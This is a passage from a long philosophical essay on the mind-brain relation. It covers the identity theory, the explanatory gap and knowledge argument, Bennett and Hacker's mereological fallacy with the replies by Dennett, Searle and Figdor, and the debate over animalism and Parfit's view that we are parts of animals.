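Russellian monists accept closure without giving up mental causation. They argue that physicists describe what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that consciousness, or something that gives rise to it, is part of this inner nature. A feeling could then have physical effects without being an extra cause. Philosophers disagree about whether this is an alternative to physicalism or an unusual version of it.

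### The argument from simplicity

The modern identity theory dates from 1956, when Place defended it as a reasonable scientific hypothesis in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*. His opponents thought they could dismiss it on logical grounds, because "pain" and "brain process" do not mean the same thing. Place agreed that the meanings differ, but replied that a man's table may be an old packing case even though "his table" does not mean "an old packing case". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, Place soon won over J. J. C. Smart, who had previously tried to explain mental life in terms of behaviour.

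Place also considered when a correlation justifies a claim of identity. The tides keep step with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks they are the same thing, whereas lightning is a motion of electric charges. He explained that the moving charges directly account for what people observe, because they produce the light that people report as a flash. The moon only moves the sea, and a tide gauge measures the sea. By the same standard, scientists could identify consciousness with brain processes once those processes explained what people report about their experiences.

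An epiphenomenalist can agree that neurons explain every report and still insist that the experience is something extra. Smart replied to this view in a 1959 paper, excerpted in MIT's *J.J.C. Smart, “Sensations and brain processes”* (2015). He thought the evidence overwhelmingly favoured the brain over the heart or liver as the organ of experience. But he conceded that no conceivable experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism, so he appealed to simplicity.

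J. J. C. Smart objected to the laws that dualists need. He expected any new basic law of nature to relate simple things, such as particles. A law connecting a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons to an ache would be unlike any other, and the ache would be a "nomological dangler", unconnected to the rest of science. He compared epiphenomenalism with the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who believed that God had created the earth a few thousand years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. No observation can refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves millions of facts about fossils unexplained.

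Smart did not think that simplicity could settle the matter alone, and he made his conclusion conditional on there being no sound philosophical argument for dualism. Simplicity decides between two theories only when both fit the facts equally well, and someone who believes that a description of neural activity leaves out part of an experience will not think that the simpler theory fits the facts.

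### Pain in other kinds of brain

Physicalists have objections to the identity theory too. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed out that a wide range of animals seem able to feel pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* includes birds, reptiles, amphibians and octopuses in that range. If pain is one kind of neural state, all these animals must be in that state whenever they are in pain, which seems unlikely given how much their nervous systems differ. Philosophers call the possibility that one mental state can take many physical forms "multiple realisation". Brains may not be necessary for some mental states, since an intelligent android could presumably think about the square root of two.

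The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* describes two replies. An identity theorist can restrict the claim to a species, or to creatures with a certain structure, so that human pain is one kind of neural state and octopus pain another. Or the theorist can say that pain is the human state *or* the octopus state *or* any other state on a long list. Both replies leave open what these states have in common that makes them all pain. If they are all pain because each does the same job in its animal, then functionalism is right about what pain in general is.

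An identity theorist could answer that pains are alike in how they feel, and that nobody knows whether an octopus's injury feels like a human one. Putnam's argument works only if the octopus shares the same state that humans have, not just one that makes it behave similarly. Functionalists can treat the two as the same, but identity theorists don't have to agree. Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, judged that "the jury is still out" on whether kinds of experience are kinds of neural state.

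A more modest identity claim is about single events rather than kinds of event. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch share hardly any parts, so being a clock is not one kind of mechanism, but each clock is still nothing more than its own mechanism. In the same way, each pain could be a particular physical event, whatever kind of event pain is in other animals. This is enough for Crick, who was writing about his readers' joys and memories, not about what joy must be in every possible creature.

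Kim doubted that physicalists could keep mental properties distinct from neural ones. If being in pain is a different property from being in a certain neural state, then the pain and the neural state seem to be two causes of one movement, and the problem of double causation returns. The usual answer is that two causes compete only if they are separate. Once the man's brain is in the right state, nothing more has to happen for him to be in pain, so his pain is not a separate cause of his arm's movement.

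### The explanatory gap and the knowledge argument

That answer assumes that the right brain state guarantees the pain, which a large minority of philosophers doubt. In a survey that Masi cites, 51.9% of philosophers called themselves physicalists and 32.1% non-physicalists.

Many of their doubts start from the failure of neural accounts to explain experience. People who learn that table salt is sodium chloride do not ask why sodium chloride is salt. But when they learn that pain is the firing of certain neurons, Papineau notes, they still want to know why the firing feels like that, or like anything. In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine called this an explanatory gap. Chalmers argues that the gap arises because physical accounts explain only how a system's parts fit together and what they do. Such accounts can explain how a brain tells red from green and produces the word "red". But even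 if scientists explained all such abilities, someone could still ask why any experience goes with them. In 1995 Chalmers named this question the "hard problem" of consciousness.

Frank Jackson used the gap to argue against physicalism. He imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. When she finally sees it, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she already knew all the physical facts and has now learned a new fact, some facts are not physical. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian biologist who studied the physiology of colour vision, was in a somewhat similar position because he had no colour vision himself.

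Chalmers adds an argument about "zombies", imaginary beings that match conscious people molecule for molecule but have no experiences. He can imagine them without contradiction, and infers that they are possible in the way that a world with different laws of nature is possible, although he thinks the actual laws rule them out. If he is right, physical facts do not by themselves guarantee consciousness.

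Each argument moves from a gap in what people can deduce or explain to a gap in the world. Some physicalists deny that there is any gap. David Lewis argued that when Mary sees red, she gains only abilities, such as recognising the colour by sight, and learns no new fact. Daniel Dennett thinks that once scientists have explained everything the brain does, nothing about consciousness remains to be explained. Chalmers replies that this denies the obvious, because experience is one of the things people wanted explained.

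A more common response is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. In her room, she could think of a certain neural state by its scientific description. Now that she has been in that state, she can also think of it by how it feels. Philosophers call this second way of thinking a "phenomenal concept". The two ways of thinking are so different that she could not have connected them by reasoning in the room, even if they are about the same thing.

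Jackson has since given up dualism, but not for this reason. According to Papineau, Jackson still believes that dualism would follow if there were phenomenal concepts.

The remaining dispute is about whether it is acceptable to posit an identity that nobody could deduce. Chalmers thinks it is not. Given all the physical facts, Mary could deduce that water is H2O, because she could see which substance fills the lakes and quenches thirst. She could not deduce that a neural state is the experience of red. The physicalist has to add that identity, which Chalmers calls "more akin to theft than to honest toil". Papineau replies that people often accept identities without deducing them. The chemists who identified salt with sodium chloride had no theory from which to derive the identity. They saw that the two always occurred together and had the same causes and effects. Similarly, nobody who hears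 that Cary Grant was Archie Leach feels that something is left unexplained. Papineau thinks people feel this about pain because, whatever they say they believe, they cannot quite believe that pain and neural firing are the same thing.

Papineau and Chalmers are partly answering different questions, since Papineau describes how people come to accept an identity and Chalmers asks what someone with unlimited knowledge could derive. The chemists' evidence may have been good enough even if they lacked a derivation that was possible in principle. So Papineau defends the belief that experiences are neural states fairly well, but he gives less support to the claim that neuroscience can explain experience. Chalmers points out that anyone who accepts the identity without deriving it has given up hope of explaining consciousness the way biologists explain genes. Crick's claim that neuroscience can explain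 experience could therefore fail even if every experience is a neural event.

### Crick on genes and the redness of red

Crick expected philosophers to tell him that he had made a category mistake, which means treating a thing of one kind as if it were a thing of another. In the introduction on Simon & Schuster's website, he answered that someone in the 1920s could have made the same objection to calling a gene a molecule, since people put the two in different categories until biologists found out what genes were. Categories are "human inventions", he wrote, and they can mislead, as the four humours misled medieval doctors. He argued that scientists should abandon reduction only if strong experimental evidence persuaded them to, and not because of a general philosophical argument.

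This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the difference between the words "mind" and "neuron" settles the question. Place had made much the same point about tables and packing cases. But the comparison does not close the explanatory gap. Biologists understood a gene as whatever passes on inherited traits, so when they discovered that stretches of DNA do this, they had explained everything they meant by a gene. It is not clear that the redness of red is likewise a matter of what something does.

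Towards the end of the book, in a passage that The Information Philosopher quotes, Crick concedes that a reader could fairly complain that he has said almost nothing about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, "except to brush it to one side and hope for the best". He offers two reasons why the problem looks so hard. First, nobody can describe the redness of red precisely to someone else, and a property that people cannot describe is difficult to explain. Second, the brain handles an immense amount of information at once while keeping a record of what it has just been doing. People have no experience of any other machine like that, so what they find by looking inward understandably seems odd to them. These suggestions might explain why people find the hypothesis hard to believe, but they do not explain the experience of seeing red.

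In a review of *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, Campbell takes Crick to be suggesting that the question of experience may eventually disappear, as the question of the Life Force did. Chalmers thinks the two cases differ. People believed in a Life Force because they doubted that chemistry could account for growth and reproduction, and they lost that reason when biologists began to account for them. Explaining everything the brain does would not similarly remove the reason for asking about experience.

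### Reduction and elimination

The story of the Life Force also has two different outcomes. Biologists reduced living things to their chemistry without denying that living things exist, but they eliminated the Life Force, concluding that there was no such thing.

The phrase "nothing but" makes it easy to confuse reducing a thing to something else with denying that it exists. Place noticed that it makes sense to say "his table is an old packing case and nothing else". Someone who says this does not deny that the man has a table. Smart said that nations are nothing over and above their citizens, which does not mean that there are no nations.

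A single theory can reduce one thing and eliminate another, as Place and Smart's account of afterimages does. After looking at a bright light, a person may seem to see a green patch floating in the air, although nothing in front of them or in their brain is green. Place and Smart concluded that the patch does not exist. The person only has the experience of seeming to see one, which resembles the experience of looking at something green, and Place and Smart reduced that experience to a brain process.

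A few philosophers have gone further and denied that there are any conscious processes, though Popper doubted that many materialists had ever believed this. Neither the causal argument nor the argument from simplicity supports this denial. One premise of the causal argument is even that mental events have physical effects, which requires that mental events exist. Neurons were supposed to explain the joys and memories on Crick's list, and a person has those joys and memories whether or not the explanation succeeds.

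## Does the brain think, or does the person?

In everyday speech, we say that a person remembers, decides and sees. Neuroscientists often say that a brain does these things. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists examples: Crick wrote that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows them, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that such statements make no sense, and so are not even false.

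### The mereological fallacy

Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. Bennett and Hacker call it the "mereological fallacy" to ascribe to a part of an animal what can be said only of the whole animal. On their view, saying that a woman's brain thinks is like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. They accept some descriptions of parts, such as that a leg hurts or a head itches. Strictly speaking, the mistake is a misapplied word rather than an invalid argument. Smit and Hacker accept this in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, but say that the mistake leads to invalid arguments.

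The philosopher Anthony Kenny had made a similar complaint in 1971. *Minds, Brains, and Capacities* explains that he thought anyone who credits a brain with understanding must say how a mass of neurons could understand anything, and may end up imagining little people inside the head. He called this the homunculus fallacy.

Bennett and Hacker rely mainly on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that only a human being, or something that "resembles (behaves like)" one, can be said to have sensations, to see or to be blind. People learn the word "pain" in connection with cries and winces, and "see" in connection with looking, reaching and dodging. Bennett and Hacker call such behaviour a criterion, which is evidence that forms part of the word's meaning. A pattern on a brain scan is a different kind of evidence, because someone must first match it with people already known to be in pain.

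The word "pain" can apply to a man who hides his pain, but he must be the kind of being that could wince. A brain has no face or limbs and cannot look, reach or dodge, but this does not make it blind. *Situated Psychopathology* compares the brain to a sandwich, which is neither awake nor asleep. If Bennett and Hacker are right, no experiment could show that a brain sees, because nobody has said what would count as a brain seeing or failing to see.

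J. Z. Young wrote that there is knowledge in the brain, "just as knowledge and information can be recorded in books or computers". In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) object that a book contains information because people who share a language can write it and read it. They think the brain is more like a tree, whose age a botanist can work out from its rings although nobody recorded it there. They also regard knowledge as an ability, which a person shows in what he says and does. His neurons make the ability possible but do not have it.

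This is a good answer to Young's comparison with books. It does not count against scientists who use "information" in a technical sense, in which one thing carries information about another if the two vary together. In that sense, tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and neurons carry information about what is in front of the eyes. Bennett and Hacker allow scientists to introduce new concepts, but they object when scientists use an old word in a new way and expect it to keep its ordinary meaning.

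In describing patients whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga said that one hemisphere was ignorant of what the other could see. Suppose a neuroscientist says of one of these patients, "The left hemisphere knows the answer." Bennett and Hacker think this is nonsense. In their view, the neuroscientist has found that the patient can say the answer and that her ability to say it depends on her left hemisphere. They accept that the cut between the hemispheres partly explains her behaviour, but think that adding "the hemisphere knows" only redescribes what still needs explaining.

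### Dennett on sort of believing

Daniel Dennett and John Searle replied to the book at a meeting in New York, and the exchange appeared as *Neuroscience and Philosophy* in 2007. Dennett agreed that a brain does not have beliefs or pains in the full sense. But he thought that part of a brain could "sort of believe" that there is an open door ahead, just as a small child with only a vague idea of what doctors are can sort of believe that her father is a doctor.

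He considered such language useful because it helps scientists break intelligence down. As the philosopher Carrie Figdor explains in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, they divide a clever ability among less clever parts, then divide those parts again, until the remaining tasks require no intelligence. Kenny's little people do no harm if this process eventually eliminates them.

Dennett also thought that Wittgenstein's rule supported his view. According to the Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, a review of the exchange, he argued that brains resemble human beings in the relevant way because neuroscientists have discovered that brains do things very like deciding and guessing. On this view, the patient's left hemisphere sort of knows the answer. It has taken in the right information and can use it to control her speech, though it could not do most of what she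 can do with the same knowledge.

Bennett and Hacker reply that the child *behaves* like someone with a belief. She says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office. If she sees the cat run under the sofa, she toddles over to look for it. No part of her brain can point, toddle or look puzzled when the cat is not there. They also ask what a sort-of belief is supposed to explain, and whether it gives a piece of brain a reason to act or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. Saying that the hippocampus "sort of remembers" does not explain how people remember.

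The first reply seems too strict, because Dennett was comparing what goes on inside the brain with what people do, and he never supposed that a hemisphere could search under furniture. The second is stronger, but its success depends on the case. The phrase "the hemisphere sort of knows" is harmless and saves time when it is short for a mechanism the scientist can describe. Otherwise, it may hide the fact that nobody has found the mechanism.

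Dennett objected more generally that no sharp line separates questions about concepts from questions about facts. Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, defends Bennett and Hacker on most points but considers this the most powerful objection to them. Crick's reply about genes and molecules supports Dennett, since "knows" might come to apply to new things, as "molecule" did.

Bennett and Hacker's position is milder than the word "nonsense" suggests. They accept that people could adopt a convention of calling a brain conscious whenever the person is. But they see no use for it, since the new sense of "conscious" would depend on the old one and would add nothing to any explanation.

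### Searle on where pain is

Searle accused Bennett and Hacker of confusing the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. Wincing may entitle a doctor to say that a patient is in pain, but the pain is a feeling, and rules for using the word "pain" cannot settle where the feeling occurs. Searle thought it occurs in the brain. He even held that a pain in the foot is "literally in the physical space of the brain", because the brain forms an image of the body and the pain is part of that image. This would explain how someone can feel pain in an amputated foot.

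Bennett and Hacker deny that they confuse being in pain with showing it, and Humphries finds that the charge of behaviourism fails. Bennett and Hacker claim only that the word "pain" makes sense when applied to beings that could show pain. But this does not fully answer Searle, who can reply that a rule about which sentences make sense does not establish what a pain is.

On the location of pain, they argue that "in" has more than one sense. If a coin is in a jacket and the jacket is in a wardrobe, the coin is in the wardrobe. But a hole in the jacket is not a hole in the wardrobe, and they say a pain is more like the hole. To have a pain in the foot is for the foot to hurt. For an amputee to have such a pain is for it to seem to him that he has a foot and that it hurts. They also argue that thinking happens wherever the thinker is, so Hacker thought of one of his arguments in a library, not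 in his prefrontal lobes.

This describes how people talk about pain, but Searle was asking about an event. A patient who tells a doctor that it hurts "in my foot" is right, but the process that constitutes the hurting could still take place in the brain. Anyone who accepts the causal argument for identifying pains with neural events has a reason to think it does.

Bennett and Hacker have a better point about who is in pain. They distinguish where a mental state is from what has it, and say Searle agrees that the distinction is important. A cricket match takes place at a ground, but the ground does not play cricket. Similarly, a toothache could be an event in a man's brain even though the man, not his brain, has it. Searle nevertheless regards consciousness as a property of the brain, which does not follow from its being located there.

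Searle's view would imply that if the patient's conscious recollection of the answer consists of activity in her left hemisphere, the recollection literally happens there. But it would not follow that the hemisphere literally knows anything. Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, reports that Searle takes such descriptions of parts of the brain as metaphors.

### Figdor's literalism

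Figdor thinks scientists who apply these words to neurons usually mean them literally. She gives many examples from research papers. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel wrote of a cell "preferring" a slit of a particular width and angle, and neuroscientists have written that way ever since. She argues that verbs adapt to new subjects more easily than nouns do. For example, "rotate" means the same for ballerinas and planets, though they have little in common.

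The comparison with rotation also gives Figdor an answer to Kenny and Dennett. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. Nobody thinks that an explanation mentioning both must be circular, or that the nuclei only "sort of" rotate. Physicists need a way to tell which things are rotating, and their equations provide one. She thinks psychologists are acquiring equations of the same kind.

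One example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. In a typical experiment, a student sees a blurred picture and presses a key to say whether it shows a house or a face. According to the model, evidence for each answer builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold, and the student then decides. Lowering the threshold makes decisions faster but less accurate, which is how people's decisions change when experimenters ask them to hurry instead of taking care. In 2014 researchers used the model to study fruit flies with a defect in a gene that also affects humans. Figdor sees no reason why part of a brain could not satisfy such a model too, and writes that "parts of men can, in principle, do what men do."

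Her view is about what the ascriptions mean and does not imply that they are true, as Smortchkova points out in *Pieces of Mind*, a review of Figdor's 2018 book of the same name. "The left hemisphere knows the answer" would mean just what it seems to mean, and scientists would have to find out whether it is true. Evidence that a hemisphere makes decisions would not be enough, because deciding and knowing are different abilities.

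The drift-diffusion model may not capture everything people mean by deciding, whereas the equations for rotation capture everything they mean by rotating. The model's mathematics also describes a grain of pollen jostled along by a current until it touches one of two walls, and the grain has not decided anything. Figdor concedes that a model's success in a new area does not guarantee that the words attached to it keep their meaning. Smortchkova adds that the model was already an abstract version of human deciding before anyone applied it to flies, so "decide" may have changed meaning at that stage.

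Figdor weakens the charge that it is nonsense to say neurons decide. If a model makes falsifiable predictions about a group of neurons, then "these neurons decide" is a testable claim, at least in the model's sense of "decide". But the model alone doesn't establish whether neurons decide in the sense that a juror does.

### The body and its surroundings

Other philosophers deny that the brain thinks by itself, but their reasons are more biological than grammatical. In *Out of Our Heads* (2009), Alva Noë argues that consciousness is like dancing, which a living creature does in its surroundings, and unlike digestion, which happens inside it. The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues in *Ecology of the Brain* (2018) that the brain connects a living body with its world. Signals constantly pass between the brain and the heart, gut and muscles, and he thinks the basic feeling of being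 alive depends on these signals.

Organoids are small clusters of brain-like tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* observes that researchers can learn only so much from an organoid's stress-hormone readings about what post-traumatic stress disorder is like for a patient. Unlike an organoid, a patient has a body and senses, and what she does changes what her brain receives next.

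The usual reply is that something is not part of the thinker just because the thinker needs it. A swimmer needs water, but the water is not part of her. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa use the name "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that one thing is part of another because the two are causally connected. A brain might need blood from a beating heart and visual experience in childhood, and still do all the thinking itself. Dreams give some support to this reply, since a dreamer may see a busy street while her eyes are closed and most of her muscles are paralysed.

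But the reply also counts against people who infer that the brain is the thinker because thinking depends on it. By the same reasoning, the thalamus would see, because seeing depends on it. Both sides need a way to decide which of the things thinking requires are part of the thinker. Noë could also answer that swimming requires water, even if water is not part of the swimmer. If seeing is like swimming, it involves more than neurons, although nothing beyond the woman's skin is part of her. This is harder to believe about experience in general than about seeing what is actually there, because people also have experiences when they dream.

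### "My brain decided"

Bennett and Hacker's charge is most useful against sentences like "my brain decided before I did", which suggests that the brain and the person each make a decision and that the brain makes its decision first. If deciding is something people do, the evidence can show at most that the neural activity leading to a person's decision began before they were aware of deciding. That might be surprising, but it would not mean that something else had made the decision.

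The charge leaves open the possibility that neurons fully explain what he did. Bennett and Hacker themselves say that a clock keeps time as a whole, though the process is "wholly mechanical". A clockmaker can explain how the clock keeps time by describing how the cogs, spring and hands work together, without claiming that any cog keeps time. Crick could likewise give up the sentence "the brain believes" and keep his hypothesis that interactions among nerve cells explain belief.

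Bennett and Hacker do reject that hypothesis, but for a different reason. They think neuroscientists can discover what makes human action possible but cannot replace explanations that mention reasons, purposes and rules. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of signing one's name. Someone who signs may be paying a bill, witnessing a will or giving an autograph, and the neural firing could be much the same each time. What the person has done depends on the circumstances, including laws and customs that exist outside anyone's head.

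This limits what the neurons in one head can explain, but more for some parts of mental life than for others. For example, a person needs a legal system to witness a will by signing it, but not to feel a toothache.

The charge also depends on the assumption that the whole human being is what thinks. Some philosophers believe that each of us is only the thinking part of a human animal. If they are right, a part of the animal does the thinking.

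## Are we brains, parts of brains, or whole animals?

The thing that does a person's thinking might end at her skin, at the surface of her brain or somewhere inside it. Which of these things she is and what she could survive are different questions, though philosophers discuss both under the name of personal identity. Many follow John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, in saying that a person lasts as long as the right kind of psychological continuity does. Olson (2015), in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?*, points out that this rule hardly says what a person is. It leaves open whether she is material, whether she has parts and where her boundaries lie, so someone could accept it and believe that she is a brain, a soul or a bundle of perceptions.

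Eric Olson, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, defends animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism. He means that you are numerically identical to a certain animal, not just that you have an animal's body. Animalism leaves open whether there are people who aren't animals, such as gods or angels. It also allows us to be more than just animals, in the way that Descartes was a philosopher but also a mathematician and a Frenchman.

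Biologists take it for granted that human beings are animals. But according to Olson, Plato, Descartes, Locke, Hume and Kant all denied it. He guessed in 2003 that nine out of ten philosophers writing about personal identity either agreed with them or said things that implied that we are not animals.

### The animal in your chair

Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, argues as follows:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
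2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the one and only thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. Therefore, you are that animal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject one of them. Few philosophers deny that there are human animals.

Philosophers who deny that animals think have to explain why a healthy human animal can't use its brain to think, and they can hardly say that dogs can think but human animals can't. Sydney Shoemaker tried to explain this by defining mental states by what they cause, including later mental states of the same subject. If surgeons moved a man's cerebrum into another head, his beliefs and intentions would have their later effects in a different animal. Shoemaker concluded that animals do not have beliefs or intentions. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, replies that a mental state only has to produce the right effects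 in normal conditions, and losing one's cerebrum is not normal.

Others say that you and the animal are two things made of the same matter, like a statue and the piece of clay it is made from. Squashing the statue flat destroys it but not the clay, so they seem to be two things, even though they were in the same place and weighed the same. On this "constitution view", the animal constitutes you as the clay constitutes the statue.

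A human animal, unlike a piece of clay, seems to think. If the animal thinks and you are something else, two beings are thinking your thoughts. This is called the problem of too many thinkers. Olson calls this result strange, but he is more troubled by how you could know which of the two you are. You may believe that you are the person and not the animal, but the animal has the same brain and the same reasons, so it mistakenly believes this about itself too. The animal also fits Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself", so it would be a second person.

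Harold Noonan proposed as a solution that "I" refers only to beings that persist through psychological continuity. On this view, when the animal thinks "I am a person", it refers to *you*, and its thought is true. Madden doubts that "I" is restricted in this way. People can use the word well without any idea of what sort of thing they are, and many believe that they were once foetuses with no mental life, which is true of the animal but not of Noonan's person.

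Animalism implies that if surgeons put your cerebrum into another head, you would not go with it. Olson admits that this is awkward, because most people think you would. But he thinks that moving a cerebrum, like moving a liver, does not move the animal it came from. He asks which is easiest to believe: that no animal can think, that a second thinker is sitting where you are, or that most people are wrong about an operation nobody has ever performed.

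### The same argument for the brain

But when you sit in a chair, a brain is there as well as an animal, so both are candidates for what you are. If the brain is thinking, and you are the only thinking being there, then you are the brain.

Bennett and Hacker would reject this argument from the start, because they think it makes no sense to say that a brain thinks. But suppose surgeons could remove your brain and keep it alive in a vat, where it could support conscious thought. Olson allows this for the sake of argument, though he notes that philosophers usually assume it without giving a reason. If the brain would think in the vat, it is hard to see how being surrounded by a skull and skin could prevent it from thinking now.

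Madden shows that the difficulty spreads beyond the brain. If an accident reduced a woman to a head, and for one moment her brain was in exactly the same state as yours, she would presumably be thinking. Your head, though still attached, is just like her on the inside, so it seems to be thinking too. The same reasoning applies to your upper half, and to all of you except your left leg. Some philosophers deny that "all of you except your left leg" is a real object, but it is much harder to deny that your head is one.

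Olson's argument therefore supports animalism less than it first appears to. It works well against the constitution view, whose defenders have to explain why only one of two physically identical things can think, or else accept two thinkers. But the premise that there is only one thinker in your chair doesn't establish which thing that is. An animalist needs a reason to deny that the brain thinks, and someone who believes that we are brains needs a reason to deny that the whole animal does.

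The view that we are brains, which Churchland's "as me" remark suggests, explains why people expect to go with their brains in a transplant. Its oddest consequence is that you weigh about three pounds and are about four inches tall, and that few of your friends have ever seen you. Olson thinks we could easily accept this if the view solved the other problems. A woman who says "I'm six feet tall" could mean that her body is, much as a driver who says "I'm parked outside" means that the car is.

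A brain preserved in a museum jar is a more serious difficulty for the brain view, because on this view you would still be there in the jar. Many people find the view attractive because it agrees with what they believe about transplants, but they don't believe that a person whose brain is kept in a museum is still there.

### Which parts are "directly involved" in thinking?

Someone who says that we are brains also has to explain why a person's boundaries are those of the brain. In *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, Olson (2015) says the only possible reason is that a thing that truly thinks must consist of all the parts directly involved in its thinking, and no others. He calls this principle "thinking-subject minimalism". It implies that your feet are not parts of you, because they do not help you think.

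Olson applies the idea of direct involvement to walking to show how little guidance it gives. A man's feet are directly involved in his walking, but it is not clear whether his swinging arms or his toenails are. If poor circulation has left too much water in his feet, the excess slows him down, but no particular molecules are the excess ones. Thinking raises similar questions. Nobody could think for long without oxygen, so the heart, the lungs and the blood vessels of the brain are all involved in some way. A supporter of the brain view has to say that their involvement is only indirect, and explain what that means.

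The cerebellum is a good test of the view that we are brains, because it holds most of the brain's neurons but seems to make little difference to consciousness. If your feet are not part of you because they do none of your thinking, it is hard to see why your cerebellum should be. You would then be only part of a brain, perhaps the cerebrum.

Whether the cerebellum is part of the thinker depends on what "directly involved" means. If it means that you could not think without the part, then the cerebellum is excluded, because a few people have lived without one. But patients have also remained conscious after surgeons removed a whole cerebral hemisphere. If a person can lose either hemisphere and still think, then by this test neither hemisphere is part of the thinker, and very little of the brain is left to do the thinking.

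A part might instead count as directly involved if it affects how well you think. Some people without a cerebellum have mild or moderate difficulties, so perhaps it counts after all. But the heart would too, since a weak heart can leave someone too faint to follow a conversation.

One could also count as parts of a person only the neurons whose activity makes up the person's thoughts at the time. This rules out the heart and probably most of the cerebellum, but it also rules out too much else. Madden notes that hearing need not involve the visual cortex, and seeing need not involve the auditory cortex. Olson makes the same point about imagining people's faces and remembering their names. If each activity has its own set of neurons, then minimalism implies that one small thing in your head imagines faces, another remembers names and a third thinks about philosophy. None of them would be the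 versatile, self-aware being that Locke called a person.

A brain theorist might answer that all boundaries are vague, including those of mountains and animals. Olson accepts that, but says there is no principled place to draw even a vague boundary around the thinking part of an animal. His objection does not show that brains do no thinking. The stomach digests food, though saliva helps and nobody can say exactly which molecules belong to the stomach. Where the stomach ends matters little, because nobody claims that we are stomachs. But someone who claims that we are the thinking parts of animals needs to be able to say which parts those are.

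### Parfit's three cases

In his lecture *We Are Not Human Beings* (2012), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we are parts of animals rather than whole animals. He had begun one of his books with the sentence "We are the animals that can both understand and respond to reasons," but later decided that this was misleading. His argument rests largely on three imaginary operations.

In the thought experiment Transplanted Head, Parfit's body is dying and so is the brain of Bernard Williams, a philosopher who held that persons are bodies. Surgeons attach Parfit's head to the rest of Williams's body. You visit the recovery room, see Parfit's head on the pillow and have a long conversation with the patient. Then a nurse lifts the blankets and you see Williams's body. Parfit says you would not conclude that you had been talking to Williams.

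Parfit added a detail to prevent animalists from saying that the animal goes where its brain goes. The surgeons move his head and cerebrum but leave behind his brain stem, which keeps his old body breathing. A living, unconscious human animal therefore remains, and it seems to be the same animal that was there before the surgery.

Olson had tried to explain away people's reactions to stories like this. He argued that in real life, someone with your memories and character is always the same animal as you, so we naturally treat mental continuity as proof of identity even in a case where it isn't. Parfit replied by imagining someone who thinks that being the same person means having the same fingerprints. We can object that a man would survive having a surgeon remould his fingertips. Saying that we only think so because people with the same brain nearly always have the same fingerprints would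 be a weak defence.

Parfit's reply shows that we cannot dismiss a counterexample to a theory just because it is unusual. But surgeons can alter fingertips, and everyone knows what would happen. The transplant is weaker evidence because nobody has seen the result.

In Surviving Head, a machine keeps Parfit's head alive instead of surgeons attaching it to another body, and he goes on talking to his visitors. He is still a person in Locke's sense, but he no longer seems to be an animal. Some animalists can accept this. Hermida (2023) explains in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism* that they take "we are animals" to be like "tigers have stripes", which is true even though a few tigers have none. "We are animals" can then be true even if the talking head is not an animal, but animalists still have to explain how the head is related to the animal that used to have it.

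In Parfit's thought experiment Surviving Cerebrum, only his upper brain is left, alive and conscious in an artificial support system. It spells out messages through one device and receives replies through another. The being sending the messages says that he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life and starts dictating the rest of his unfinished book. Parfit thought that a visitor might have doubts on seeing a cerebrum in a vat, but that most people, on reflection, would agree that he was still there. It could hardly matter whether the cerebrum was still covered by bone and skin.

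Parfit also mentioned real cases. Some conjoined twins share most of a body below the neck but have two heads and separate thoughts, and nobody doubts that they are two people. An injury in 1983 left Nancy Cruzan, an American, in a vegetative state for seven years. Her parents put two dates on her gravestone, "Departed January 11 1983" and "At Peace December 26 1990". Parfit took them to mean that Nancy had gone when her cerebrum stopped working, and that the animal had lived on.

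The inscription could equally mean that everything valuable in her life had ended in 1983. Olson thinks most families regard the patient in the hospital bed as their relative. People also look at an ultrasound picture and say "that was me", though the foetus had none of their memories or beliefs. Ordinary beliefs about real cases therefore do not clearly favour either side.

### The embodied part view

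Parfit concluded that each of us is the "conscious, thinking, and controlling" part of a human animal. He took the idea from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who says we are the minds of human animals. Parfit preferred to call this part a person.

The view is meant to solve the problem of too many thinkers. An animal digests food by having a stomach that digests, and Parfit said that it sneezes by having a nose that sneezes. Nobody thinks this creates a problem of too many sneezers. Likewise, an animal thinks by having a part that thinks, so there is only one episode of thinking and only one thing that does it directly.

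The nose is a poor example, since a nose without lungs could not sneeze. The stomach is a better one, but it shows only that an animal can do something through one of its parts. To show that we are the thinking part, Parfit needed to add that each of us is whatever thinks our thoughts most directly. He found this premise in the work of Olson, who had written that if one of two beings thinks for itself and the other has its thinking done for it, "you are the one that thinks on its own." Parfit agreed, and said the animal is the one that has its thinking done for it.

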